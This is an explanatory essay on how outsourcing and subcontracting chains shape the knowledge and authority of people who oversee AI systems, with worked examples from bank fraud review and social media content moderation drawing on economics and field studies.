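# Human oversight of AI across outsourcing and subcontracting chains

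## Who stands between the company that builds an AI and the person who watches it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a moderator rechecks a post that a classifier has marked as hateful, or a reviewer decides whether a payment that a model has marked as fraud may go through. Lawmakers and companies rely on these people as a safeguard. They often work for a contractor or subcontractor, although people usually picture them as employees of the organisation whose system they oversee.

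An overseer in that position still needs enough knowledge to see that something is wrong and the power to do something about it. Outsourcing spreads that knowledge and power over several organisations, and it is not obvious which of them ends up with either.

### An invented chain

Suppose a software company builds a model that scores bank payments for the likelihood of fraud. That company is the *developer* (the "provider" in EU law). A bank licenses the model and runs it on its customers' payments, which makes the bank the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The model holds back a few thousand payments a day for a person to review. The bank prefers not to hire reviewers, so it contracts a business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which does office work for other companies. The BPO firm is a *vendor*. It has too few staff at night, so it fills the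 night shift through a staffing agency. The agency is a *subcontractor* because its contract is with the vendor and not the bank. On that shift, the *overseer*, the person whose job is to check what the model has done, is an agency worker who may never have spoken to anyone at the bank.

Each contract between two organisations in this chain is one *contractual layer*. The overseer's own employment contract does not count, so a reviewer on the bank's payroll is zero layers from the bank. A day reviewer on the vendor's payroll is one layer from the bank and two from the developer. The night reviewer is two layers from the bank and three from the developer.

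The chain is made up of ordinary business services. *Financial Crime & Compliance*, a sales page from the BPO firm TaskUs, offers banks a mix of AI and human review for their alerts. Crisil, another firm that sells such work, describes its procedure for suspicious transactions. A first-level reviewer who cannot settle an alert sends precise questions to the department concerned, and the alert stays "under review" until the reply comes. If the reply is late or does not settle the matter, the alert becomes a case and goes to a second level of analysts. Passing a case or a warning to someone with more authority is called *escalation*.

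Real chains can also be more complicated than the invented one. Firstsource's *Fraud operations* advertises a system that sorts fraud alerts into four risk tiers before any analyst sees them. A vendor that brings its own model is also a developer, and its reviewers receive alerts that have passed through two models, one that raises them and one that rates their urgency.

### What an overseer needs

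*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. Later work has taken up this account widely.

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The night reviewer has this over a payment if pressing "release" really releases it.
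- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Someone badly short of sleep may fail this condition, and so may someone whose task is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
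- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the other people affected.

This is a conceptual argument, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. On their view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. In outsourced work, this means that if the night reviewer lacks the knowledge or power to catch a fraud, the reviewer is not morally responsible for missing it, even if the vendor's procedures put the reviewer's name on the decision.

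*Intervention knowledge* is the part of epistemic access that an overseer needs to recognise a fault and choose the right response. *Intervention authority* is the kind of causal power an organisation can grant, namely the power to change an outcome, a rule or the running of the system. A person can have causal power without this authority, as when a night reviewer pulls out a network cable without permission.

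Self-control and fitting intentions still matter. Night work strains attention, and vendors commonly judge their reviewers by a *quality score*, usually the share of decisions that match the answer the client expects. A reviewer judged this way has a reason to agree with the bank even when the bank is wrong. Targets can also discourage proper review within a single organisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Robodebt, an Australian scheme, sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory have overridden the notices, but management prized volume, and many employees passed them without proper review.

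The concept is now more organisational than it was in the 2024 definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, developed from a 2025 research seminar, that rests on two processes: monitoring, which depends on knowledge, and intervention, which depends on control. For monitoring to work, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A chain of contracts most plainly affects availability. The night reviewer sees the alert but may not know about the customer's call to the bank that evening, or the developer's notice that it updated the model last week.

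Gaube and colleagues argue that spreading oversight over people, ranks and organisations may often be necessary, because an operator, a developer and a compliance officer see different things. They ask that someone allocate the tasks explicitly. When they tried their framework on a hiring system, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

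Some gaps in reviewers' knowledge also arise without outsourcing. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under fifteen seconds an answer. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they said they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their own role and some insight into how the AI reached its grades. These were four small groups in a workshop, but they knew the subject and had the organisers in the room, so they started with more knowledge and support than the night reviewer has.

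### Three levels of authority

An overseer's authority is *formal* if someone has granted it on paper and *effective* if the overseer can use it in practice, a distinction economists draw between formal and real authority. Formal authority can be worthless if it is not effective. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, such as when a stop button does not work or a workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. According to the EDPS, advisers had the formal power to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026)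 calls purely formal authority "fictional human oversight" and proposes that organisations test whether reviewers have the time, evidence, expertise and protection to judge independently.

Authority also differs in scope. Suppose the model holds back thirty rent payments in an hour, all to one property company with a new account number. The reviewer can release or block each payment. Replacing or cancelling a single output like this is an *override*. But more payments to the company will soon arrive, and to keep the model from holding those too, someone has to change the rule, for example by exempting the company or altering how the model scores new accounts. If the model has started to hold back nearly everything, someone may need to take it out of service.

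What is the right response? That depends on why the payments look odd. The company may have changed banks. A fraudster may have sent its tenants false account details, in which case releasing the payments would be a disaster. Or last week's update may have broken the model. The reviewer can see the pattern and cannot tell these explanations apart. In the invented chain, knowledge and authority fall out like this:

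| Level | Who holds the knowledge | Who holds the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one outcome: release or block a payment | The night reviewer sees the alert; the bank knows the customer | The night reviewer, within the vendor's procedure; the bank's investigators after escalation |
| Changing the rule: exempt a payee, move a threshold, retrain the model | Reviewers see the pattern; the bank knows its customers and losses; the developer knows how the model scores | The bank for exemptions and thresholds; the developer for the model itself |
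| Stopping the system: take the model out of service | Reviewers see the flood of alerts first; the developer knows what the update changed; the bank knows what can replace the model | A named manager at the bank; the developer, if it withdraws the model |

The night reviewer has some knowledge at every level but authority at only one. The bank is in a difficult position too. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that organisations that buy in AI answer for its outcomes but have limited insight into the model and its training data. This is a proposition rather than a measured result, but it describes the bank well, since the bank may change a threshold without knowing why the scores moved.

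The night reviewer does not necessarily need more authority. A reviewer who could exempt payees without anyone else's approval would be worth bribing, and switching off a fraud model at night lets real fraud through. Sterz and colleagues accept that in some settings it is enough for the overseer to be able to override an output and forward the problem to the system's provider. Faas and colleagues also count handing the intervention to someone else as a way of intervening. Passing a problem on works only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it in time.

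The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sets a higher standard for stopping a system. It lists the override of one decision separately from "stop-the-line" authority over the whole system, and it includes operators' ability to halt the system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. The checklist is a self-assessment aid for EU institutions and does not bind banks. Protection from reprisal is the hard condition to meet for an agency worker, because the agency can decline to offer another shift even if the bank promises not to punish a false alarm.

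### People who watch and people who label

The fraud reviewer acts while the system runs, as do content moderators, remote assistants who help driverless taxis, and reviewers of health-insurance claims. Other outsourced workers handle the material developers use to build and test a system. *Annotators* label the data and *raters* judge sample outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the phrase "human in the loop" has come to cover all of this, from preventing harm and authorising actions to producing training data. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020), a study of platform workers in France, similarly places the work on a continuum that spans preparing AI, verifying it and impersonating it.

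Annotators can't withhold payment or stop a car, but they often meet a fault before the system that will inherit it exists. When the instructions have no category for what is on the screen, the annotator is the first to find out, and if they have to guess, the guess goes into the data as the correct answer. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed twenty experts across the supply chain for automated driving. One recalled doubt over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. Others described having no way to flag unusual cases and no feedback loop, so the same mistakes came back. The interviewees were mostly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so these accounts come mostly from people further up the chain than the annotators.

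Tubaro and colleagues note that platform workers also do not always know the purpose of a task. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), managers often regard annotators as adversaries who may game the system for pay. Such distrust can discourage annotators from reporting that the instructions make no sense.

Watching an AI and labelling data for it can overlap. Firstsource trains its alert ranking on six to twelve months of past transactions and investigation outcomes, so a fraud reviewer's decisions can become training data. If a reviewer wrongly releases a payment, a later model may learn to treat similar payments as safe.

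### Why firms outsource, and three things that get confused

Companies outsource for ordinary reasons. Tubaro and colleagues report that platforms offer clients labour on demand, at a fraction of the cost of salaried staff and usually faster. TaskUs also advertises language and time-zone coverage and the ability to enlarge a team quickly, which a bank with a night-time backlog would value. It promises better accuracy too, but that claim comes from a sales page, which doesn't show what banks get. The claim may be true, because a vendor that reviews alerts for twenty banks could recognise a scam that a single bank has not yet seen.

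In outsourced AI work, contractual distance, geographic distance and low pay vary separately. People tend to picture this work as far away and badly paid, and much of it is. Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), a radio report on data annotators, described gig workers across the globe doing tasks for "subcontractors of subcontractors", with low pay and little information about the project.

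*Contractual distance* is the number of contractual layers between the company that builds an AI and the person who oversees it. *Geographic distance* is how far the overseer sits from the people who run the system. The Reserve Bank of India's draft directions to banks define outsourcing as the use of a third party, including companies in the bank's own corporate group. A sister company nearby is therefore an outsourced supplier, while the bank's own employees in a branch abroad are not. ACT, a business process outsourcing firm, sells its support for fraud and credit risk onshore, nearshore or offshore, so a client can move the work overseas without changing the number of contracts. Pay also varies, and can be high, as when a hospital hires a specialist doctor through an agency.

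These problems need different remedies. An overseer abroad may not know that a local festival explains a burst of payments, but training could fix that. A poorly paid overseer may leave within months, taking their experience with them, and better wages might prevent that. Neither training nor better wages would entitle a night reviewer to see the developer's update notice or to ask the bank to change a threshold. Someone would have to change the contracts. A study that finds weak oversight at a cheap offshore vendor has not yet shown whether the cause is location, pay or the contracts.

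## Why might oversight weaken with each added contract?

Suppose two fraud reviewers live in the same city and earn the same wage, but one works for the bank and the other for an agency two contracts away. Economists have several reasons to expect worse oversight from the agency worker, most of which they worked out decades ago for ordinary firms and public services. The oldest is that messages get lost as they pass along the chain.

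### Losses that multiply

The economist Oliver Williamson wanted to know why firms do not grow without limit. His answer, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), was that each level of an organisation carries out only a fraction *a* of what the level above intends. Suppose *a* is 0.9. A manager then does 90% of what the director wants, and a worker does 90% of what the manager wants, so the director gets 81%. Over *n* such links the fraction is *a*ⁿ. (A firm with *n* levels of staff has *n* − 1 links between them, so some versions of the formula have *n* − 1 instead.)

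Oversight can weaken even when nobody is lazy or dishonest. Williamson expected some loss of control even where everyone shares the director's goals, and more where they don't. As evidence, he cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described eighteen people redrawing an owl in turn, each from the previous person's sketch, and ending up with a recognisable cat. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, revisit Williamson's model and quote a recent review of such experiments, which found that errors become more likely as links are added.

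Warnings can also get lost on the way up. Suppose the night reviewer suspects that last week's update broke the fraud model. Only the developer can fix it, and the warning must pass through three contracts to get there: agency and vendor, vendor and bank, bank and developer. If 80% of warnings get through each contract, 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reach the developer. If the developer's instructions get through at the same rate on the way back, only 26% of warnings lead to the right instruction appearing on the reviewer's screen.

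If the reviewer also has a direct line to the developer that works only 30% of the time, a warning is lost only when both routes fail. That happens in 0.49 × 0.70, or 34%, of cases, so 66% of warnings get through. The direct line is much less reliable than any single link in the chain, but it helps because it bypasses the chain.

The 80% and the 30% are invented, and the results assume that each link loses warnings at random, independently of the others, and that nobody notices a loss and tries again. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

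| What happens to the warnings | Share that arrives |
|---|---|
| Three links each lose a random 20% | 51% |
| All three links lose the same 20% | 80% |
| Two links pass on 95% and one passes on 57% | 51% |
| Each sender notices a loss and tries once more, with the same odds | 88% |
| Random losses, plus an independent direct line that works 30% of the time | 66% |
| The same, but the direct line carries only warnings that the chain also delivers | 51% |
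| The same, but the direct line carries only warnings that the chain loses | 81% |

In a chain of three contracts, if every manager drops the same awkward warnings, all of those warnings are lost at the first contract. If one link is much worse than the others, removing a good link hardly helps. A direct reporting line helps most when it carries warnings that a vendor has reasons to withhold. Resending a warning works only if the sender learns that it was lost and the recipient did not drop it on purpose.

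Feedback can also make things worse. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's version of the model, a boss uses what she already knows to decide what to ask, so poor information leads to poor questions, which lead to poorer information. They simulated ten organisations over a hundred rounds of decisions each, and control collapsed in eight, suddenly and at unpredictable moments. The collapses appeared only when they assumed that distortion grows disproportionately as information gets worse, and they say that such a simplified model proves nothing. Still, the mechanism is easy to recognise. For example, a bank that asks its vendor for monthly false alarms in twelve categories will not hear about a fault in a thirteenth.

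Economists also disagree about whether the number of levels matters. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, argued that the number of levels does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and point to a mathematical refutation. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) kept Williamson's model and used simulations of three to eleven levels to compare remedies, including a second, parallel hierarchy.

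A more basic difficulty is that Williamson was describing levels inside one firm, and a bank that employs its own reviewers has team leaders and department heads too. If a vendor's managers simply replace the bank's, the number of links stays the same. Cutting out levels also leaves each remaining manager with more people to deal with. A bank that dropped its vendor and hired ten agencies directly would have fewer contractual layers but less time for each agency. So the multiplication alone does not show that outsourcing weakens oversight without a reason why a link between two firms should lose more than a link within one.

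### Who really decides

One possible reason is that contracts separate the right to decide from the information needed to decide well. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) trace the gap between formal and effective (or "real") authority to who has the information. A boss can overrule a subordinate at any time, but a boss who knows nothing about the matter risks picking something worse. If their interests are not too far apart, the boss does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate suggests, so the subordinate effectively makes the decision.

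In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss learns the relevant facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss decides when informed, so the subordinate has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Suppose a fraud manager at the bank learns the facts in 10% of difficult cases and the vendor's analysts learn them in 60%. The manager decides 10% of the cases, the vendor in effect decides 54%, and in the remaining 36% neither knows enough to decide on the merits. The organisation in Aghion and Tirole's model does nothing in those cases, but a bank has to do something with the payment, and it will most likely follow the AI's score.

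*E* falls when the boss has too many subordinates to supervise. Urgency has a similar effect because a boss with little time to investigate is more likely to approve a proposal with little or no review. Both conditions are common in a fraud queue.

Outsourcing may give the vendor more authority, so it doesn't necessarily strip the overseer of it. The bank may keep the right to set the review procedure while the vendor, which knows how the queue behaves, sets it in practice. The bank may also move the model's threshold, but if only the developer understands the scores, the bank will probably move it to wherever the developer suggests. The night reviewer is in a weaker position than the vendor or the developer, because someone with formal authority can rubber-stamp a reviewer's suggestion only if it reaches them.

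Whether the bank can simply share what it knows depends partly on how hard that knowledge is to pass on. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, call knowledge "specific" if it is hard to pass on and "general" if it is easy. Decisions go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge. An organisation can arrange this either by passing the knowledge to the person with the right to decide, or by giving that right to someone who already has the knowledge.

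Moving the knowledge is harder than it looks. The bank could pass on the customer's call from that evening in a few seconds if it knew which call mattered. Because it doesn't, it would have to pass on all of its calls, and the reviewer would have to read them. Jensen and Meckling include all of that information, most of it useless, when they consider how hard it is to transfer the one useful fact. Summaries would leave less to read, but they remove the details that make specific knowledge valuable. For example, a monthly total would hide the striking pattern of thirty rent payments held in one hour, counting them only as thirty more false alarms.

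Someone who is given the right to decide may use it for their own ends, as a bribed reviewer would. Jensen and Meckling call this the control problem.

A contract plausibly makes it harder and more expensive to give reviewers more information or more authority. Within a bank, a manager can open a database to a reviewer or raise the reviewer's limit with an email. If the reviewer works for a vendor, the bank may need a confidentiality clause, a new price and a lawyer to make the same change. Information and authority can therefore stay where the original contract put them, even when everyone acts in good faith.

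### What the fee pays for

Economists call contracts incomplete because no contract can describe every situation in advance. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this idea to outsourcing in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with prisons as their main example. A private contractor keeps the money it saves by cutting costs, even when the cuts harm quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A public employee running the same prison needs approval for such cuts and keeps little of the savings, so they have less reason to make them. The contractor also has more reason to look for improvements. The case for keeping a service in-house is therefore strongest where cost cuts do a lot of harm that the contract can't prevent.

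Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If a job has several parts and pay depends on the part that is easy to measure, people shift their effort away from the rest. The employer may then do better with a flat wage than with a bonus. A reviewer's speed is much easier to measure than their judgement.

Suppose the bank pays its vendor $2 for each alert it closes, and a reviewer costs the vendor $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute. One alert in fifty is a real fraud, which costs the bank $2,000 if the reviewer releases it. A quick look takes three minutes and catches 70% of frauds, while a careful look takes six minutes and catches 90%.

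| | Quick look | Careful look |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the vendor per alert | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Vendor's profit per alert | $0.80 | −$0.40 |
| Bank's expected fraud loss per alert | $12 | $4 |

The careful look saves the bank $8 and costs the vendor $1.20 more than the quick look, so both could gain if the bank paid for it. But the bank can't tell how carefully anyone looked. If it raises the fee to $4, the careful look becomes profitable, but the quick look is still $1.20 more profitable.

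Suppose the bank checks the vendor's work by rechecking 5% of alerts, and finds every mistake in them. Quick looks miss four more frauds per thousand alerts than careful looks, so the recheck catches one extra miss in every five thousand alerts. The bank would have to fine the vendor $6,000 per miss caught, three times the loss from the fraud itself, to make careful looks worthwhile for the vendor. Few vendors would sign such a contract. If the recheck yields only a quality score, it rewards agreement.

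The vendor has even less incentive to encourage warnings. If a reviewer spends fifteen minutes writing up the odd pattern in the rent payments, the vendor forgoes five quick looks and $10 in fees. If the broken model holds back a thousand extra payments a day, the vendor earns an extra $800 a day in profit until someone fixes it. Even a vendor that conceals nothing can prevent warnings by giving its reviewers no time to write them.

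The per-case fee causes much of the trouble in this example, but a different fee would cause different problems. Paying by the hour would reward slow work instead of haste, and paying by savings would push reviewers towards whichever answer saves money. Employees with quotas face similar pressures, as the Robodebt staff did. Contracts add a preference for things that both sides can count, because a client that wants to withhold payment from a vendor needs evidence it could show a court, whereas an employer can promote someone for good judgement without defining it. The vendor's wish to keep the contract counteracts these pressures, and may do so strongly if the bank can tell good reviewing from bad.

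Some evidence suggests that instructions about countable results survive more layers than instructions about behaviour. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* (Ouchi, 1978) used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control by results with control of how people behave. Control by results passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study covered departments, not vendors, but it suggests that Williamson's single fraction *a* is too simple. An instruction to close twenty alerts an hour could reach the night shift intact even when an instruction to take care with unusual tenants has been lost.

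### Out of sight

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that people in a chain often don't know that the others exist. They use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the rest of its supply chain. An organisation generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but may know nothing beyond that.

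In the invented chain, the agency knows about the vendor and perhaps the bank, while the developer knows about the bank and perhaps the vendor. Neither knows about the other. The agency's reviewer, who saw the model misbehave, may therefore not know whom to warn, and the developer, which knows what the update changed, may not know that there is anyone to ask.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single organisation knows enough about both how an AI system was built and how people use it to assess its risks. Documents that describe one model or one dataset are of limited help because they don't show how firms are connected. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data moves through the chain and legally requiring firms to disclose who supplies whom. Their argument is conceptual and concerns AI services sold online. They did not measure how much of the chain any organisation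 can see.

*Position is Power* (2025) describes chains in which each firm can add standing instructions, or system prompts, to a language model but sees only its own. An overseer who notices a strange answer may have no way to find out whose instruction produced it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that firms withhold what they know about risks mostly for commercial confidentiality. It adds that some risks arise only when several firms' components interact, so no firm can warn of these in advance.

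Even people who can see a problem may regard it as someone else's. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was other people's job. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead further down the chain, whose firm built virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between himself and the users. Some teams handed their ethics paperwork to contractors.

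One interview shows how looking at the data can reveal a problem. An engineer watched a client's training videos of garment workers at their machines from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She knew enough to object but apparently had no official way to do so. Her team could stall because their employer had enough slack, but a reviewer paid per alert has none.

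Contracts probably explain less of the weakening of oversight than the phrase "supply chain" suggests. Widder and Nafus trace much of it to modularity, the habit of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing about the other parts. Modularity also divides teams within a company. At one firm, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, while the researcher who talked to customers did not. Some ties between firms also survived. One company cancelled a contract after press reports about how the customer was using its software, and another participant preferred customers to register by email so that his team could stay in touch with them. The interviews record what people believe about their responsibilities, but do not show how often a fault went uncorrected as a result.

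### The case for outsourcing oversight

These arguments all concern what happens after someone notices a fault, but a vendor may be much better at noticing faults in the first place.

Suppose the bank's own staff notice 40% of the model's faults and, generously, that all their warnings get through. A specialist vendor's reviewers notice 90%, but their warnings pass through two contracts, and 20% are lost at each. The bank then hears about 58% of the faults if it relies on the vendor, compared with 40% if it relies on its own staff. At this rate of loss, the two extra contracts are worthwhile if the vendor notices at least 1.6 times as many faults as the bank's staff.

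A gap of that size is plausible. If nobody at the bank reads Tagalog, its staff will miss errors in alerts that depend on Tagalog messages. If the bank's team goes home at six, a fault that starts at seven will continue all night. A vendor can spread the cost of training and night shifts over many clients, but a small bank cannot.

Outsiders may also be more independent than employees. Managers discouraged Robodebt's staff and the Polish job advisers from overriding the system, and neither group worked for a distant subcontractor. A vendor's reviewer does not report to the executive who bought the model and would look foolish if it failed. But the vendor wants its contract renewed, perhaps by that same executive. A vendor with fifty clients can risk annoying one, but a vendor that gets most of its income from a single bank may be less independent than an employee protected by labour law.

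In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's has a reason to withhold information, because a well-informed boss will overrule them more often. Someone who holds the right to decide can't be overruled, so they can speak freely and have more reason to investigate. On this view, a bank that gives its vendor real decisions to make might learn more from the vendor than from its own subordinates. The argument doesn't apply to a bank that outsources the work but keeps every decision.

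### Telling the two cases apart

The cleanest test would be to plant known faults and track them. A bank that splits one alert queue between its own staff and a vendor's, with pay and location matched, could add the same artificial alerts to both halves, including a pattern that only a rule change would fix. It could then record who noticed the pattern, who reported it, whether the report reached someone able to change the rule, and how long that took. If contracts are the problem, vendor staff will notice as much as employees do, but more of their reports will get lost afterward, especially with two contracts rather than one. If the defenders of outsourcing are right, vendor staff will notice enough additional faults to outweigh any lost reports, and the bank will still hear of more faults.

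Records of overrides are easier to get, but their meaning is less clear. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that people censor themselves when they expect to lose. If the bank never reverses its vendor's decisions, it may trust the vendor, or its reviewers may have learned to agree with the model. Cases with a known right answer would distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer with real authority should overrule the model mainly when it is wrong.

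A change of contract can also show how contracts affect oversight. If a bank moves a vendor's reviewers onto its own payroll without changing their wages, desks or software, any rise in useful warnings suggests that the outsourcing contract was suppressing them. If warnings rise when the same vendor switches from charging per alert to charging per hour, the per-alert fee was suppressing them, and the bank could have kept the vendor and changed only the fee. If a vendor's reviewers disagree with the model less often in the months before a contract renewal, their independence depends on the client's goodwill.

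To run such comparisons across many firms, researchers need to know how many contracts separate each overseer from the developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little documentation of which organisations in AI supply which others.

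## What can an outsourced content moderator decide?

Content moderators decide which posts may stay on a social media platform, and much of their work is checking posts that software has flagged. The platform usually both develops and deploys that software, so a moderator employed by a vendor is only one contract away from the developer, while the bank's night reviewer was three away. If only the number of contracts mattered, moderators would have far more influence over the AI than the night reviewer has.

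### One post, from flag to rulebook

In a hypothetical city, people have started threatening shopkeepers from a religious minority and calling them "lamp-sellers". A user posts that it is time to clear the lamp-sellers out of the market, which locals will read as a threat. The platform's list of slurs does not include the word because it became a slur only in the past month.

A classifier scores the post first. Moderators and vendor managers in India told Ahmad (2023), in *Who moderates my social media?*, that the most extreme material, such as child sexual abuse, never enters moderators' queues. The lamp-seller post is less clear-cut. Its words about clearing people out give it a middling score, so it goes to a person. How soon it gets there may depend on another model. According to Fortune (2020), Facebook began using AI that year to set the order in which posts reached its 15,000 moderators,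 many of them contractors. Posts came up sooner if they looked like serious violations or seemed likely to spread. The platform's engineers normally control these systems, although Ahmad found that some vendors supply their own filters.

The post then joins a queue at the vendor. Vendors have separate queues for hate speech, spam and so on, and Ahmad found that after a training period they assign moderators to queues mostly arbitrarily. It is therefore largely luck whether anyone from the city sees the post.

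In this case the moderator who opens the post grew up there and knows what "lamp-sellers" means. What she can do depends on the contract. Some of the moderators in Ahmad's research could delete a post and even ban its author, while others could only tag the post with the policy it seemed to break. Both groups had to choose among decisions that the client's policies prescribed. If the hate-speech policy covers only listed slurs and "lamp-sellers" isn't one of them, the correct decision under that policy is to leave the post up.

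The vendor's quality analysts and team leaders rank above the moderator. They check moderators' performance, and under some contracts they make the final decision on tagged posts. They use the same rulebook as moderators, so an analyst who has never heard the nickname will count its removal as a mistake.

To get "lamp-sellers" onto the list, someone has to tell the platform's policy team. Ahmad describes how policies and software come down from client to vendor, but describes no regular route by which a moderator's observation goes back up. Some platforms surely have one. Without it, authority over the post looks like this:

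| | This post | The list of slurs | The classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Deletes it under some contracts, only tags it under others | None | None |
| Vendor's analysts and team leaders | May reverse the moderator or make the final decision | None | None |
| Vendor's managers | Choose who works on the queue | Can raise the matter with the client | Control only filters the vendor supplies |
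| Platform's policy team | Can decide it after escalation | Decides | Can ask for changes |
| Platform's engineers | Set the score at which a person sees it | None | Decide |

### What the client keeps

Ahmad carried out 35 interviews in India between January and April 2019. Nine were with moderators, six with vendor managers and three with "content operators". Content operators moderate content or supervise freelancers at domestic and regional platforms. The rest were with domestic social media companies, trade unions and civil society groups. No international platform took part. Moderators were hard to find, partly because they sign non-disclosure agreements and have job titles such as "process executive". The study is small, predates platforms' use of large language models for moderation, and shows the work mostly from the vendor's side.

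In the contracts Ahmad describes, the platform writes the policies, organises the training and either builds the moderation software or sets strict standards for it. The vendor handles hiring, wages, leave and workplace disputes. Moderators who miss their monthly targets are first warned, then moved to simpler work, and finally given notice. A moderator therefore reports to managers who can dismiss her but can't change a rule she thinks is wrong.

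Even a large vendor can have little control over its moderation work. Cognizant, a multinational IT services firm, moderated content for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, until 2020, when it left the business even though leaving was expensive. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, gives two reasons for the exit. Cognizant had received bad publicity about working conditions at its Arizona site, and Meta controlled the work so closely, through its own software and algorithmic management, that Cognizant could not move into more valuable parts of it.

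In Aghion and Tirole's model, a vendor might gain effective authority by knowing the work better than its client. If Ahmad has read Cognizant's experience correctly, a client can prevent this by having moderators work inside the client's software. The client can then record every decision and how long it took, so it needs the vendor much less as a source of information. But the software won't record why a moderator hesitated over the lamp-sellers unless she has a place to write down her reasons.

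Ahmad's account of Cognizant's motives is an interpretation, and bad press might have been reason enough to leave. Meta's project went to similar vendors, and in Hyderabad Cognizant transferred most of its workforce to another large subcontractor. Ahmad complains that workers transferred this way typically find the same surveillance, low pay and poor prospects at the new firm. Such transfers can help oversight by keeping experienced moderators in the job when a vendor leaves, but the new employer can't give them more say over the rules if the client still writes them.

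### Seconds and scores

A moderator who has the power to delete a post may still be unable to use that power well. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed commercial moderators in India, and watched some of them work by screen-share, for a study in *New Media & Society*. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), their summary of the results, reports that after vague training, moderators had to decide within seconds, with at least 95% accuracy, under policies that kept changing.

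That target can penalize a moderator who knows more than the rulebook. The moderator from the lamp-sellers' city reviews 800 posts in a shift and makes ordinary mistakes on 32 of them. Another 16 posts use the new nickname. If she leaves them up, she scores 96% and passes. If she removes them, an analyst working from the rulebook counts 48 mistakes, and she fails with 94%.

A target based on agreement is reasonable, because a platform with thousands of moderators can't let each of them apply their own rules. A moderator who dislikes shopkeepers, for example, might make up rules against them. Scoring moderators on agreement protects users from that, but it also treats informed disagreement the same as a careless click.

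Time pressure also affected moderators' decisions. One moderator of audio content at an Indian platform told Chatterjee and colleagues that she would never recommend "de-ranking" a post, which means making it less visible. She had formal authority to de-rank, but it took four steps in the software, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two, and her targets left too little time for the extra steps. She skipped the posts that were due for de-ranking, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

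Another moderator's supervisor told her to delete every word highlighted in yellow on a profile. The researchers watched her do so without considering the context. She was meant to supply judgement that the software lacked, but in practice she carried out its suggestions by hand. A moderator working this way would leave the lamp-seller post alone, because none of its words would be highlighted.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from outsourcing. Chatterjee and colleagues blame productivity targets and insecure jobs, but do not compare vendor staff with a platform's own employees under the same targets.

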